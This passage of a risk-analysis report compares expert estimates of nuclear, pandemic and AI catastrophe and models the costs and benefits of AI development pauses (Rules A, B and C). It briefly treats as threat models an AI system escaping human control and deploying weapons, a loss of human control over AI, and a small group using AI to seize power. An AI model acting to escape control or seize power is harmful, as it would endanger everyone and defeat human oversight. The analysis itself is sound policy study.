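Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran a larger survey on nuclear war alone. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, they asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. Participants took the task seriously; the median one spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words. But most of them lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, where some of the most likely wars would begin.

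Comparing this survey with others shows how much the estimated risk depends on which outcome is measured. Williams and colleagues converted several earlier results to yearly figures. The table adds Ord's estimate and the result of their own survey, converted to a yearly figure over a 20-year period.

| Nuclear event | Who made the estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
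| Nuclear weapons used in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| At least 10 million deaths | 110 experts, 2024 | about 0.25% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies | 12 experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.11% |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 0.001% |

The top figure is about 2,000 times the bottom one. Most of that difference comes from measuring different outcomes rather than from disagreement about nuclear war, since an attack can happen without killing millions, and a war can kill millions without ending civilisation. Comparing the top figure with Ord's estimate for AI would make nuclear war look about 20 times as dangerous as AI, but by Ord's own figures AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

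The superforecasters' answers are also inconsistent. Those in the 2022 tournament put the yearly chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, at about 0.05%. Those in the 2024 survey gave almost the same yearly chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million. If both were right, almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million. The two groups were different and answered two years apart, but the mismatch suggests that estimates this small are normally off by a factor of several.

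The survey can still help estimate how a rule would affect the risk through a particular conflict. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. The 5% covers both the case with an invasion and the case without one, so the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 3.3% ≈ 5%). If a rule lowered the chance of an invasion from 25% to 20%, it would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 0.05 × (10% − 3.3%), or about a third of a percentage point. This may overestimate the reduction, because an invasion would also be a sign that relations were worse than people had thought, and preventing it would not repair them.

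### What past wars can tell us

Another way to estimate the risk of a great-power war is to count past ones. Ord defines a great-power war as one between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs. If only the two world wars count, the rate over the 126 years from 1900 to 2025 was about 1.6% a year. Including the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, raises the figure to 2.4%.

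If we start counting in 1946 and leave out Korea, there have been no such wars in 80 years. The risk is still not zero, so a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with a war and one without. This gives an estimate of 1 in 82, or 1.2% a year. It is a rough starting point that ignores everything known about present conditions.

People disagree about whether large wars have become rarer. Those who think they have can point to nuclear deterrence, and the less worried participants in the nuclear survey emphasised its long record. Sceptics reply that large wars have always been rare, so a long gap between them could be luck.

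The estimated rate of world wars depends heavily on the starting year. From 1900 to 1945 there were two in 46 years, or 4.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of the next 80 years passing without another would be only about 3%, which suggests that something changed. Counting from 1816, after the Napoleonic Wars, gives the same two wars in 130 years, or 1.5% a year. At that rate, an 80-year gap would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Starting in 1900 singles out an exceptionally violent period, but starting in 1816 assumes that the years before modern armies and alliances are relevant to today's risk. With so few wars to count, statistics alone cannot settle the matter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that participants in the tournament were also unsure how to work out a base rate for such a rare event.

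The base rate offers a rough check on the experts' forecasts. If the yearly chance is 1.2% to 2.4% for a great-power war and 0.25% for a nuclear catastrophe, and all such catastrophes came from great-power wars, then between a tenth and a fifth of those wars would have to end with nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. That share is plausible, though the true one should be somewhat lower because the experts also expected some of the danger to come from India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, and Israel and Iran.

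### Existential catastrophe or expected deaths

The ranking of risks can depend on which outcome is measured. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction probability for each risk by its catastrophe probability gives a rough estimate of how likely they thought such a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

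| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors on islands and in remote villages. An AI system with the goal of killing everyone might keep looking for them. Many participants doubted that it would, because people in remote places would be no threat to it, and some thought the task was too difficult. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that participants' main disagreement about nuclear war was over nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow if smoke blocked the sun.

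Ranking the dangers by expected deaths, the number of people each would kill multiplied by its probability, can give a different order. Assume that 8 billion people are alive, and that a catastrophe short of extinction kills the same share of them whether AI or nuclear weapons cause it. At a share of 10%, the superforecasters' figures imply about 37 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 and 44 million from AI. At 20%, they imply 69 million from nuclear weapons and 58 million from AI. The order changes at about 14%, and nobody knows whether the true share is above or below that.

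Smaller disasters count for more when risks are measured in expected deaths. Covid may have killed more than 25 million people, according to Ord, but it never threatened humanity's survival. A pandemic of that size once a century would add 25 million expected deaths. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000 per century, which adds only 800,000 expected deaths even if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. An analyst who counts expected deaths would therefore treat another Covid as the larger problem, while one interested only in existential risk would ignore it.

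The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey of 2008 put the chance of a million people being killed by 2100 at 15% for nuclear terrorism and 30% for nuclear war. It put the chance of extinction at 0.03% for nuclear terrorism and 1% for nuclear war. A rule that prevents terrorist attacks may therefore save many lives but barely change the chance of extinction.

Calculating expected deaths also requires the mean of the forecasts, but most surveys publish medians. If five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 20%, the median is 0.4% but the mean is about 5%. The median ignores how high the highest forecasts are, which is sensible if those forecasts are wrong but dangerous if one of them is right.

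People who care about future generations have a reason to focus on existential catastrophe, because extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. Others think that people now alive should count for more, or doubt that anyone can estimate such small probabilities. An assessment can leave this unsettled by keeping one total for existential catastrophe and another for expected deaths. The choice between them then matters only when a rule lowers one total but not the other, and readers can see that the verdict in those cases depends on a value judgement.

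### Where each disaster counts

A disaster can fit several headings but should be counted under only one when adding up the effects. The deliberate release of a pathogen counts under pandemics, whether a terrorist, a criminal or a government is responsible. This includes a release by a terrorist who had help from a chatbot, although that is also terrorism in the ordinary sense. The terrorism heading covers other terrorist attacks, including those with bombs, chemicals or stolen nuclear weapons.

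Deaths in a war between states over AI count under war, even if fear of a rival's superintelligence caused it. If a government released a pathogen during that war, deaths from the outbreak would count under pandemics and all other deaths under war. If an AI system that has escaped human control releases a pathogen or uses any other weapon, the deaths count under AI's own risk.

Published estimates do not follow these rules exactly. Participants in the tournament listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI might kill people. The question about nuclear weapons covered any deaths that would not have happened without them. A nuclear war started by an AI system could therefore count towards both the AI estimate and the nuclear estimate, so adding the two could count it twice.

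Counting the same attack twice can reverse the verdict on a rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without Rule A there is a 0.05% chance each year that terrorists use an AI model to make and release a deadly pathogen, and that the rule lowers this to 0.03%. Suppose the rule also delays medical research, which adds 0.03 percentage points of equally serious risk. A team studying pandemics and a team studying terrorism each find that the rule lowers risk by 0.02 points. An analyst who adds their results gets a benefit of 0.04 points, which is more than the 0.03 points of added risk, and recommends the rule. But both teams counted the same attack, so the real benefit is 0.02 points and the rule does more harm than good.

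## Work out what delay costs in exposure to other dangers

McAleese treats it as almost true by definition that an aligned superintelligence could end the other threats to humanity. An aligned system would not be a danger itself, and one far more capable than people could prevent disasters that people cannot, such as an asteroid strike. A rule that delays such a system therefore leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. This counts against the rule even if it makes neither disaster more likely in any given year.

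How much danger a delay adds depends on how long the rule postpones superintelligence, how dangerous the world is in the meantime, and how much of that danger superintelligence would remove. The delay also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. Models that weigh the added danger against the safety gained give answers ranging from launching at once to waiting for decades, mostly because they include different drawbacks of waiting.

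### The simplest model

Bostrom attributes a minimal version of this calculation to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. In it, a single decision-maker chooses when to launch a superintelligence. S is the probability that humanity survives until the launch, r is the probability that the launch causes an existential catastrophe, and δ is the background hazard, the yearly risk from everything else. The probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is S(1 − r).

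Waiting lowers S at a rate of δS a year, but safety research lowers r. At the best moment to launch, the two effects cancel out:

−δS(1 − r) − Sr′ = 0

Here r′ is the yearly change in r, which is negative while safety improves. Dividing by S(1 − r) and rearranging gives:

−r′/(1 − r) = δ

The left side is the percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as that chance grows faster than the background hazard reduces the chance of survival.

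If research reduces r at a steady proportional rate λ, then −r′ = λr, and the best risk at which to launch is:

r* = δ/(δ + λ)

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk and research reduces that risk at a rate of 10% a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting lowers the total risk until the launch risk reaches r*, which is about 1%. That takes about 30 years. If the hazard is 1% a year, r* is about 9%, and reaching it takes only 8 years. Including the hazard during the wait, the total risk falls from 20% to about 4% in the first case but only to 16% in the second.

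Ord's estimates for everything except AI imply a background hazard of slightly less than 0.1% a year, so the second case assumes a hazard about ten times as high as his. Even then, a one-year delay is worthwhile. It reduces the launch risk from 20% to 18.1%, and after subtracting the added exposure to other dangers, humanity's chance of surviving rises by about 1.1 percentage points. A one-year delay would do net harm only if the background hazard exceeded about 2.4% a year.

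The rate of safety progress matters just as much. If research reduces the risk of launching by only 2% a year, the best wait grows to about 72 years with a 0.1% hazard, but with a 1% hazard it is best to launch at once. If research achieves nothing, it is best to launch at once however risky that is, because a constant hazard kills everyone eventually. This odd result arises because the decision-maker in the model can reduce the hazard only by launching.

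Different people may also use different values of δ. A government that fears a nuclear attack on its own country might put its yearly risk of destruction at 1%, although the risk of human extinction is far smaller. It would then accept a 9% launch risk when 1% would be best for humanity. Under Rule B, the joint pause by the United States and China, the two governments most exposed to a nuclear war might therefore want to resume sooner than everyone else would like.

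### The order in which technologies arrive

McAleese makes a similar comparison with Ord's figures. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk, and that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. If progress is steady, each year of research then reduces the risk from AI itself by one percentage point.

He first compares this with the state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics. Together they add about 0.003 points of risk a year, roughly 1/300 of what a year of research removes. If these were the only other dangers, he says, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

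But engineered pandemics and other future technologies are far more dangerous. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. McAleese combines these into a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that developing superintelligence sooner might reduce total risk if the dangers from other technologies are greater than those from AI, or are growing.

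The two totals are similar, but the 8% is spread over a century. If it is spread evenly, a year's delay adds about 0.08 points of risk, so on McAleese's assumptions a year of research still removes about 12 times as much risk as the delay adds. He also says that his estimate of research progress need only be right to within a factor of ten. That is true for the comparison with state risks but not for this one, because a year of research that removed 0.1 points instead of 1 would barely make up for the added exposure.

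The risk may not be spread evenly, though, so the effect of a delay depends on how dangerous the years between the original launch date and the new one are. If the whole 8% fell between 2040 and 2045, each of those years would carry about 1.6 percentage points of risk, more than a year of research removes. Delaying superintelligence from 2042 to 2043 would then do more harm than good, but delaying it from 2030 to 2031 would add almost no exposure, because it would still arrive before the dangerous years.

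Some technologies may also carry a transition risk of their own. Suppose a new kind of nanotechnology will appear in 2040 and has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe unless a superintelligence already exists to manage it. Delaying superintelligence from 2039 to 2041 would add 5 percentage points to the risk from nanotechnology, while delaying it from 2036 to 2038 would add nothing.

This is the argument for building superintelligence first, so that people face only one dangerous transition without its help. McAleese calls it a "reordering" strategy and points out that its main weakness is that it leaves less time for alignment research. In the example, bringing superintelligence forward from 2041 to 2039 removes 5 points of risk but loses two years of research, which adds back 2 points on his assumptions. Bringing it forward from 2050 would add back 11 points. The strategy therefore works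 only when the dates are close, and nobody knows the date of either technology.

### Counting the deaths of people now alive

Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays because he counts ordinary deaths. His simplest model puts the highest acceptable risk at 97%, but it compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and assumes a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

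His next model asks when to launch. People die at a rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year before a successful launch and at a rate m₁ of 1 in 1,400 afterwards. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at rate λ, people now alive gain the most expected years of life from a wait of:

t* = (1/λ) ln[p₀(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, an immediate launch is best for them. The formula is close to Binder's with a background hazard of 2.5% a year, about 25 times what Ord's figures imply. The table compares the two, assuming research reduces the launch risk at 10% a year.

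| What counts as the cost of waiting | Best risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk of 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 39 years |
| Existential risk of 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| Deaths of people now alive | 19% | Under 4 months | 9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait is nine years. At 50% a year, the best wait is about five years, because the work is soon done. At 1% a year, there is no reason to wait, because too many people would die before research made much difference.

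Other versions give different numbers but the same general pattern. If people care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life are worth less to them and the best wait becomes longer. It also becomes longer if they are reluctant to gamble with the life they already have. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best wait becomes shorter.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short pause. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. His constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year implies three times as many. The model's figure is too high because it applies an average rate from the first day, whereas real death rates are low for young people and rise with age.

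This difference can change whether a one-year wait is worthwhile. If a superintelligence with a 20% risk were ready today, launching it would give people an average of 1,120 more years of life. Waiting a year would lower the launch risk to 18.1%. The average would then fall slightly, to 1,119 years, with Bostrom's death rate, but rise to about 1,139 with the actual death rate.

### Objections to counting only the living

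In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. The analysis also measures mainly how long and how well people live, although many care about what happens after their death. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

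Bostrom anticipated part of this. He accepts that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. In online discussion of the paper, he added that he was not claiming the paper's moral view was correct, only that it might form part of a more complete one. He also said that governments already put the interests of living citizens first. Haggstrom finds this kind of disclaimer unsatisfactory because policymakers may act on the conclusion and ignore the qualification.

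If people cared enough about future generations to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they would accept a much longer delay. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, they would accept a wait of almost 11 years instead of under four months, and the launch risk would fall to about 7%.

The formula also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the launch risk can be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model would justify killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

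The dispute is partly about whether extinction deserves special treatment. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* showed that very long delays can be justified if they make existential catastrophe less likely, because so many future lives are at stake. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies that essay as the intellectual basis for treating AI differently from housing, medicine or even war, and rejects the case for delay built on it. Someone who shares that scepticism will give more weight to the 62 million people who die each year. But few of them die in wars, pandemics or terrorist attacks, so most of these deaths count against delay separately from any exposure to those three dangers.

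### Pausing early or late

A year's pause may improve safety more at some times than at others. In Bostrom's more elaborate model, researchers make moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because they can study only its predecessors. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work. Safety then improves very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year, until the easy problems are solved.

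Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. In a version with safety tests, the launch date depends on the results, coming sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Rules B and C stop training for a year whatever researchers find, so the pause may end too early if the tests go badly or too late if they go well. If the rules came into force long before AGI, they would also miss the period when Bostrom's model assumes safety work is most productive, though no one has measured this.

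The main drawback of a late pause is that the world may be more dangerous by then. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, direct swarms of drones, disrupt politics or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. The same systems could also improve medicine, but new treatments need long trials, so he expects any sudden change in death rates to be for the worse. A pause then would leave the world exposed to these dangers without the more capable AI that might counter them.

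To test this, he doubles the yearly death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 once AGI is possible, which shortens the best pauses only modestly. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million extra deaths a year, so more plausible increases should have little effect on his results. An increase in background danger matters much more to someone who counts only existential risk. In the earlier example, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% cuts that person's best wait from 30 years to 8.

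A pause that starts before such systems exist avoids this problem while it lasts, because nobody can misuse a model that hasn't been built. But it leaves researchers with only weaker systems to study.

### How much safety a month buys

Every model so far assumes a rate of safety progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines what regulators can promise when they do not know that rate. In its model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is a loss of human control, so even the hazard that continues during a pause is part of AI's own risk, not the background hazard.

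The value of one more month of pause is:

v = mA − w

Let A be the total hazard still to come, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the hazard of using the current model for another month. A pause helps if mA is greater than w. Early on, the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so a pause helps. Near the end, the current model is dangerous and less hazard remains, so a pause is less likely to help.

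The numerical example takes its assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It assumes that development, starting from an AI that fully automates software engineering, takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The total hazard A is therefore 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 75%. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.117 units of hazard. Starting shortly before month 16, a pause adds hazard instead.

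Adding the background hazard to w makes little difference in this example. A hazard of 1% a year is about 0.0008 a month, less than a hundredth of the value of the month's research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, and research were just as productive, a month of delay would still remove about ten times as much hazard as it added.

This doesn't show that pauses work, though, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The value of m comes from assuming that a 12-month pause would reduce that risk from 75% to 40%, and that assumption rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy.

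If research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. A rule that limits the share of computing power used to make AI more capable raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. Making researchers work with older AI models raises it by 16.8 points.

An early one-year pause still lowers the chance by 4.7 percentage points even if research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This result is the opposite of the usual worry about an overhang, and it assumes that a large jump in capability is no riskier than several small steps of the same total size.

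Proposals for slowing AI often include promises to limit the monthly risk and to keep the delay short enough that a rival cannot catch up. It may be impossible to keep both. In the example, the final model without any protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes about 17 months. A one-year delay gives the company 30 months in total, but it also has to build the model in that time.

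If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, the company can keep them by spending the first year entirely on safety and then developing at the original speed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive nothing until month 30. Between 57% and 69%, we can't tell from the model whether any plan could keep both promises.

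The model also qualifies Bostrom's case for pausing late. If safety research stays equally productive and its findings carry over to later models, the best time to pause is at the start. If research productivity triples as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time is after about nine months, and the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. That gain is small, and waiting would expose the world to more capable systems before the pause began.

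### Whether superintelligence would remove the other dangers

Delay adds exposure only to dangers that superintelligence would have removed. If superintelligence removed half of the background hazard, people would face the other half whenever it was launched, so only the removed half would count against delay. With a 1% background hazard, a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay would then rise from 8 years to 14.

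AI may not provide complete protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that some problems may arrive before AI can solve them. For example, AI might disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to manage that disruption well. A small group might also use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence would probably not restore the balance of power, because that group would control it.

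The risk of war also depends on the AI owner's goals. A superintelligence that faithfully served one government might help it defeat its rivals instead of making peace with them. "Aligned" in these models therefore has to mean more than obedient. A system that avoided the risks from AI itself could still leave much of the risk of war in place.

Protection may also take time to arrive after the launch. A superintelligence could design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to accept it. Nuclear weapons would not disappear immediately either. A fixed lag does not change how much exposure a delay adds, because the lag is the same whenever the launch happens. But if the lag is long and governments could shorten it by preparing in advance, they could use some of the time gained from a pause to do so.

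### What the three example rules would cost

The background hazard estimates in the previous section allow a rough calculation for each rule. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% from any cause and 0.38% from AI. The difference suggests a background hazard of about 0.008% a year, although subtracting the two is not strictly valid because both are medians. Ord's figures for other technologies suggest about 0.08% a year. The last column uses 1% a year as a deliberately pessimistic case.

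The table assumes that Rule A, the testing rule, delays superintelligence by one month and that Rule B, the joint pause, delays it by a year. For Rule C, the American pause, it uses nine months, which is the delay if American companies start nine months ahead of Chinese ones. It also assumes that superintelligence would remove every other danger at once, so the true added exposure should be lower than the table shows unless the danger is concentrated in the months the rule adds.

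| Rule | Delay | Hazard of 0.008% a year | Hazard of 0.08% a year | Hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 0.0007 points | 0.007 points | 0.08 points |
| B | 12 months | 0.008 points | 0.08 points | 1 point |
| C | 9 months | 0.006 points | 0.06 points | 0.75 points |

Except in the pessimistic case, a rule needs to improve safety only a little to offset the added exposure to other dangers. For Rule B, reducing AI's own risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Rule C adds slightly less exposure, but that doesn't make it better, because it also provides less time, and Chinese developers may not use that time for safety.

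The nuclear experts forecast a 0.25% yearly chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, which implies at least 25,000 expected deaths for each year of delay. A pandemic like Covid once a century adds about 250,000 a year. These numbers are large enough to matter for a rule that barely affects the risk from AI itself, but small compared with the 80 million expected deaths that correspond to a one-percentage-point change in the chance that everyone dies.

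None of this accounts for how a rule could itself change the yearly hazard, for example by making war more likely. A confrontation over a suspected secret training programme could easily add more risk than the extra year of exposure.

### Slow the dangerous technologies instead

Waiting to launch advanced AI is less dangerous if governments can reduce the background hazard by other means. One way is what Bostrom calls "differential technological development", which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. McAleese applies this idea to AI, arguing that if governments slow advanced AI, risky synthetic biology and nanotechnology together, while researchers work on AI safety and biosafety, humanity gains time for alignment without facing the other dangerous technologies first.

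Governments can change the order of arrival in this way without speeding up superintelligence. In the earlier example with nanotechnology due in 2040, delaying superintelligence from 2039 to 2041 added 5 points of risk. If governments also delayed nanotechnology until 2042, superintelligence would still come first, and the delay would not add those 5 points.

A similar approach could postpone a problem until superintelligence can help with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a temporary agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System. People could then use superintelligence to think about how to govern such settlement before it began.

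Coordination would be difficult because a country that will not slow its AI for fear of a rival may be just as unwilling to slow its biotechnology. McAleese accepts this and adds that a war or worsening relations between the great powers would make cooperation even harder. He thinks delaying AI by an extra year might still reduce total risk if other technologies went ahead, but that delaying it by centuries would not.

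Separating dangerous technologies from protective ones is also hard, since the same knowledge can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen. Better air filters and disease surveillance are easier cases, because they protect people without giving an attacker much help. Governments could fund them with or without a pause, and each reduction in the background hazard would make waiting less dangerous.

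Rule A follows this approach on a small scale, because it blocks help with biological weapons while letting other uses of AI continue. Rules B and C stop all the largest training runs, including those for models that might strengthen defences. Exempting defensive work would reduce that loss, but inspectors would have to judge what a model was for before anyone had trained it. Developers would also have a reason to describe every large run as defensive.

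## Estimate what slower growth does to risk

The estimate of the harm from delay so far assumes that the yearly risk of war or a pandemic is the same with or without a rule, but slower growth could change that risk. The argument is that a rule slows AI, the economy then grows more slowly, and a poorer society is less safe or more likely to fight. The effect can shrink at each step, because halving spending on AI doesn't halve economic growth, and a country that is 1% poorer isn't necessarily closer to war.

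### How much a rule would slow the economy

AI already raises output through an investment boom (Rubinton and Patro, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, 2026), but economists still debate what it will do for productivity. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimate spending on AI software, data centres, power and computers added 0.73 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, so AI accounted for about a third of that growth.

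Other estimates vary a lot. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a Harvard economist's calculation that almost all American growth in early 2025 came from data centres and related technology. Rubinton co-wrote an analysis that put the share at 39% for the first nine months of 2025, but told ColoradoBiz that this was probably the maximum, because it included software, computers and research unrelated to AI. At the high end, an economist at the investment firm Apollo says AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to American growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*).

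A pause would slow growth less than these figures suggest. If data centres stopped hiring builders, other projects could hire some of them. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI is already crowding out other investment, and notes that construction of buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Rules B and C would also let firms keep learning to use existing models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity has so far been small.

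But a pause could do more damage than estimated if it frightened investors. The National Memo argues that gains in share prices are supporting household spending and that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse of the AI boom. A ban on the largest training runs might start that collapse, especially if investors doubted that it would end on time.

The calculations below assume that a one-year pause would halve AI's direct contribution to American growth. Output would then end the year about 0.4% lower than otherwise, a loss of roughly $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy. The calculations also include a harsher case in which share prices crash and output ends the year 3% lower.

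### A postponed gain or a lasting loss

Suppose AI will raise output by 10% over ten years, at one percentage point a year. If a rule delays the whole gain by a year, output is about 1% lower than it would have been for ten years, and then the gap closes. If a rule instead permanently lowers the growth rate by 0.1 points, output is about 1% lower after ten years and 5% lower after 50.

Rules B and C would mostly postpone gains, if companies resumed where they stopped. Rule A has no end date, but it would also postpone gains if every model arrived one month late. It would cause a lasting loss if the delays added up from one model to the next, or if some companies decided not to develop models because of the cost of testing.

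*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates the losses to an AI company's customers in an example. Under the plan that gives them nothing until month 30, they lose only 13% of the value of five years' services, because the later services are worth much more. If safety research is as productive as the example assumes, a plan with smaller losses is possible, under which they lose about half the value over two years and 4.1% over five.

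Those numbers come from judgements about a scenario, and they cover only AI services. If those services were worth 2% of national output, losing 13% of them would lower output by about 0.26%. The cost of a testing duty such as Rule A to the whole economy is still a guess.

### Why faster growth could be safer

The best-developed argument that slower growth is dangerous comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They start with a world in which the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Some levels are more dangerous than others, for example when many people can make pathogens but few countries can detect an outbreak early. Total risk is the yearly hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

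X = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, Ȧ is the speed of progress, and e^(−X) is the chance of surviving. If a dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.1% a year and lasts 20 years, it adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 10 years and adds about 1 point.

Faster progress therefore lowers total risk even when it brings the most dangerous stage closer, because people have to pass through that stage anyway. This is true only if technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress for good also makes a catastrophe certain, because even a small constant hazard destroys civilisation in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. Each year might be safer than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs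 again.

One reason they expect later technology to be safer is that people will be richer. In the second part of their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner allows dangerous technologies as they arrive and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more of it for safety and the hazard falls. This rise and fall resembles the Kuznets curve for pollution, which gets worse as countries industrialise and improves once they are rich.

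How far the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is greater than 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only in this second case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, which they consider a central estimate.

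In their numerical example, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If all technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.07 points per year of progress.

Most of that benefit comes from spending less time in danger, which the cost of delay already includes, so adding it again would count the same years twice. The only extra effect to add is that slower growth leaves people poorer at a given date, which raises the hazard very slightly. Once people have begun paying for safety, a 1% lower level of technology raises the annual hazard by about 0.2% of its value, from 0.1% to 0.1002%.

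Before that point, technology is still adding danger and nobody is paying to reduce it, so a 1% lower level of technology instead makes the hazard about 1% smaller. In the example, the turning point is about 25 years away. A slowdown today would therefore make each of the next few years slightly safer, but it would also lengthen the dangerous period.

### When the result fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse a slowdown of all technology, whereas a rule about AI slows only AI and whatever depends on it. In one of their examples, speeding up dangerous technology while protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI might fit this example if its abilities could advance much faster than research on controlling it. But if AI would speed up vaccines and disease detection more than it helped attackers, slowing AI would remove more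 protection than danger.

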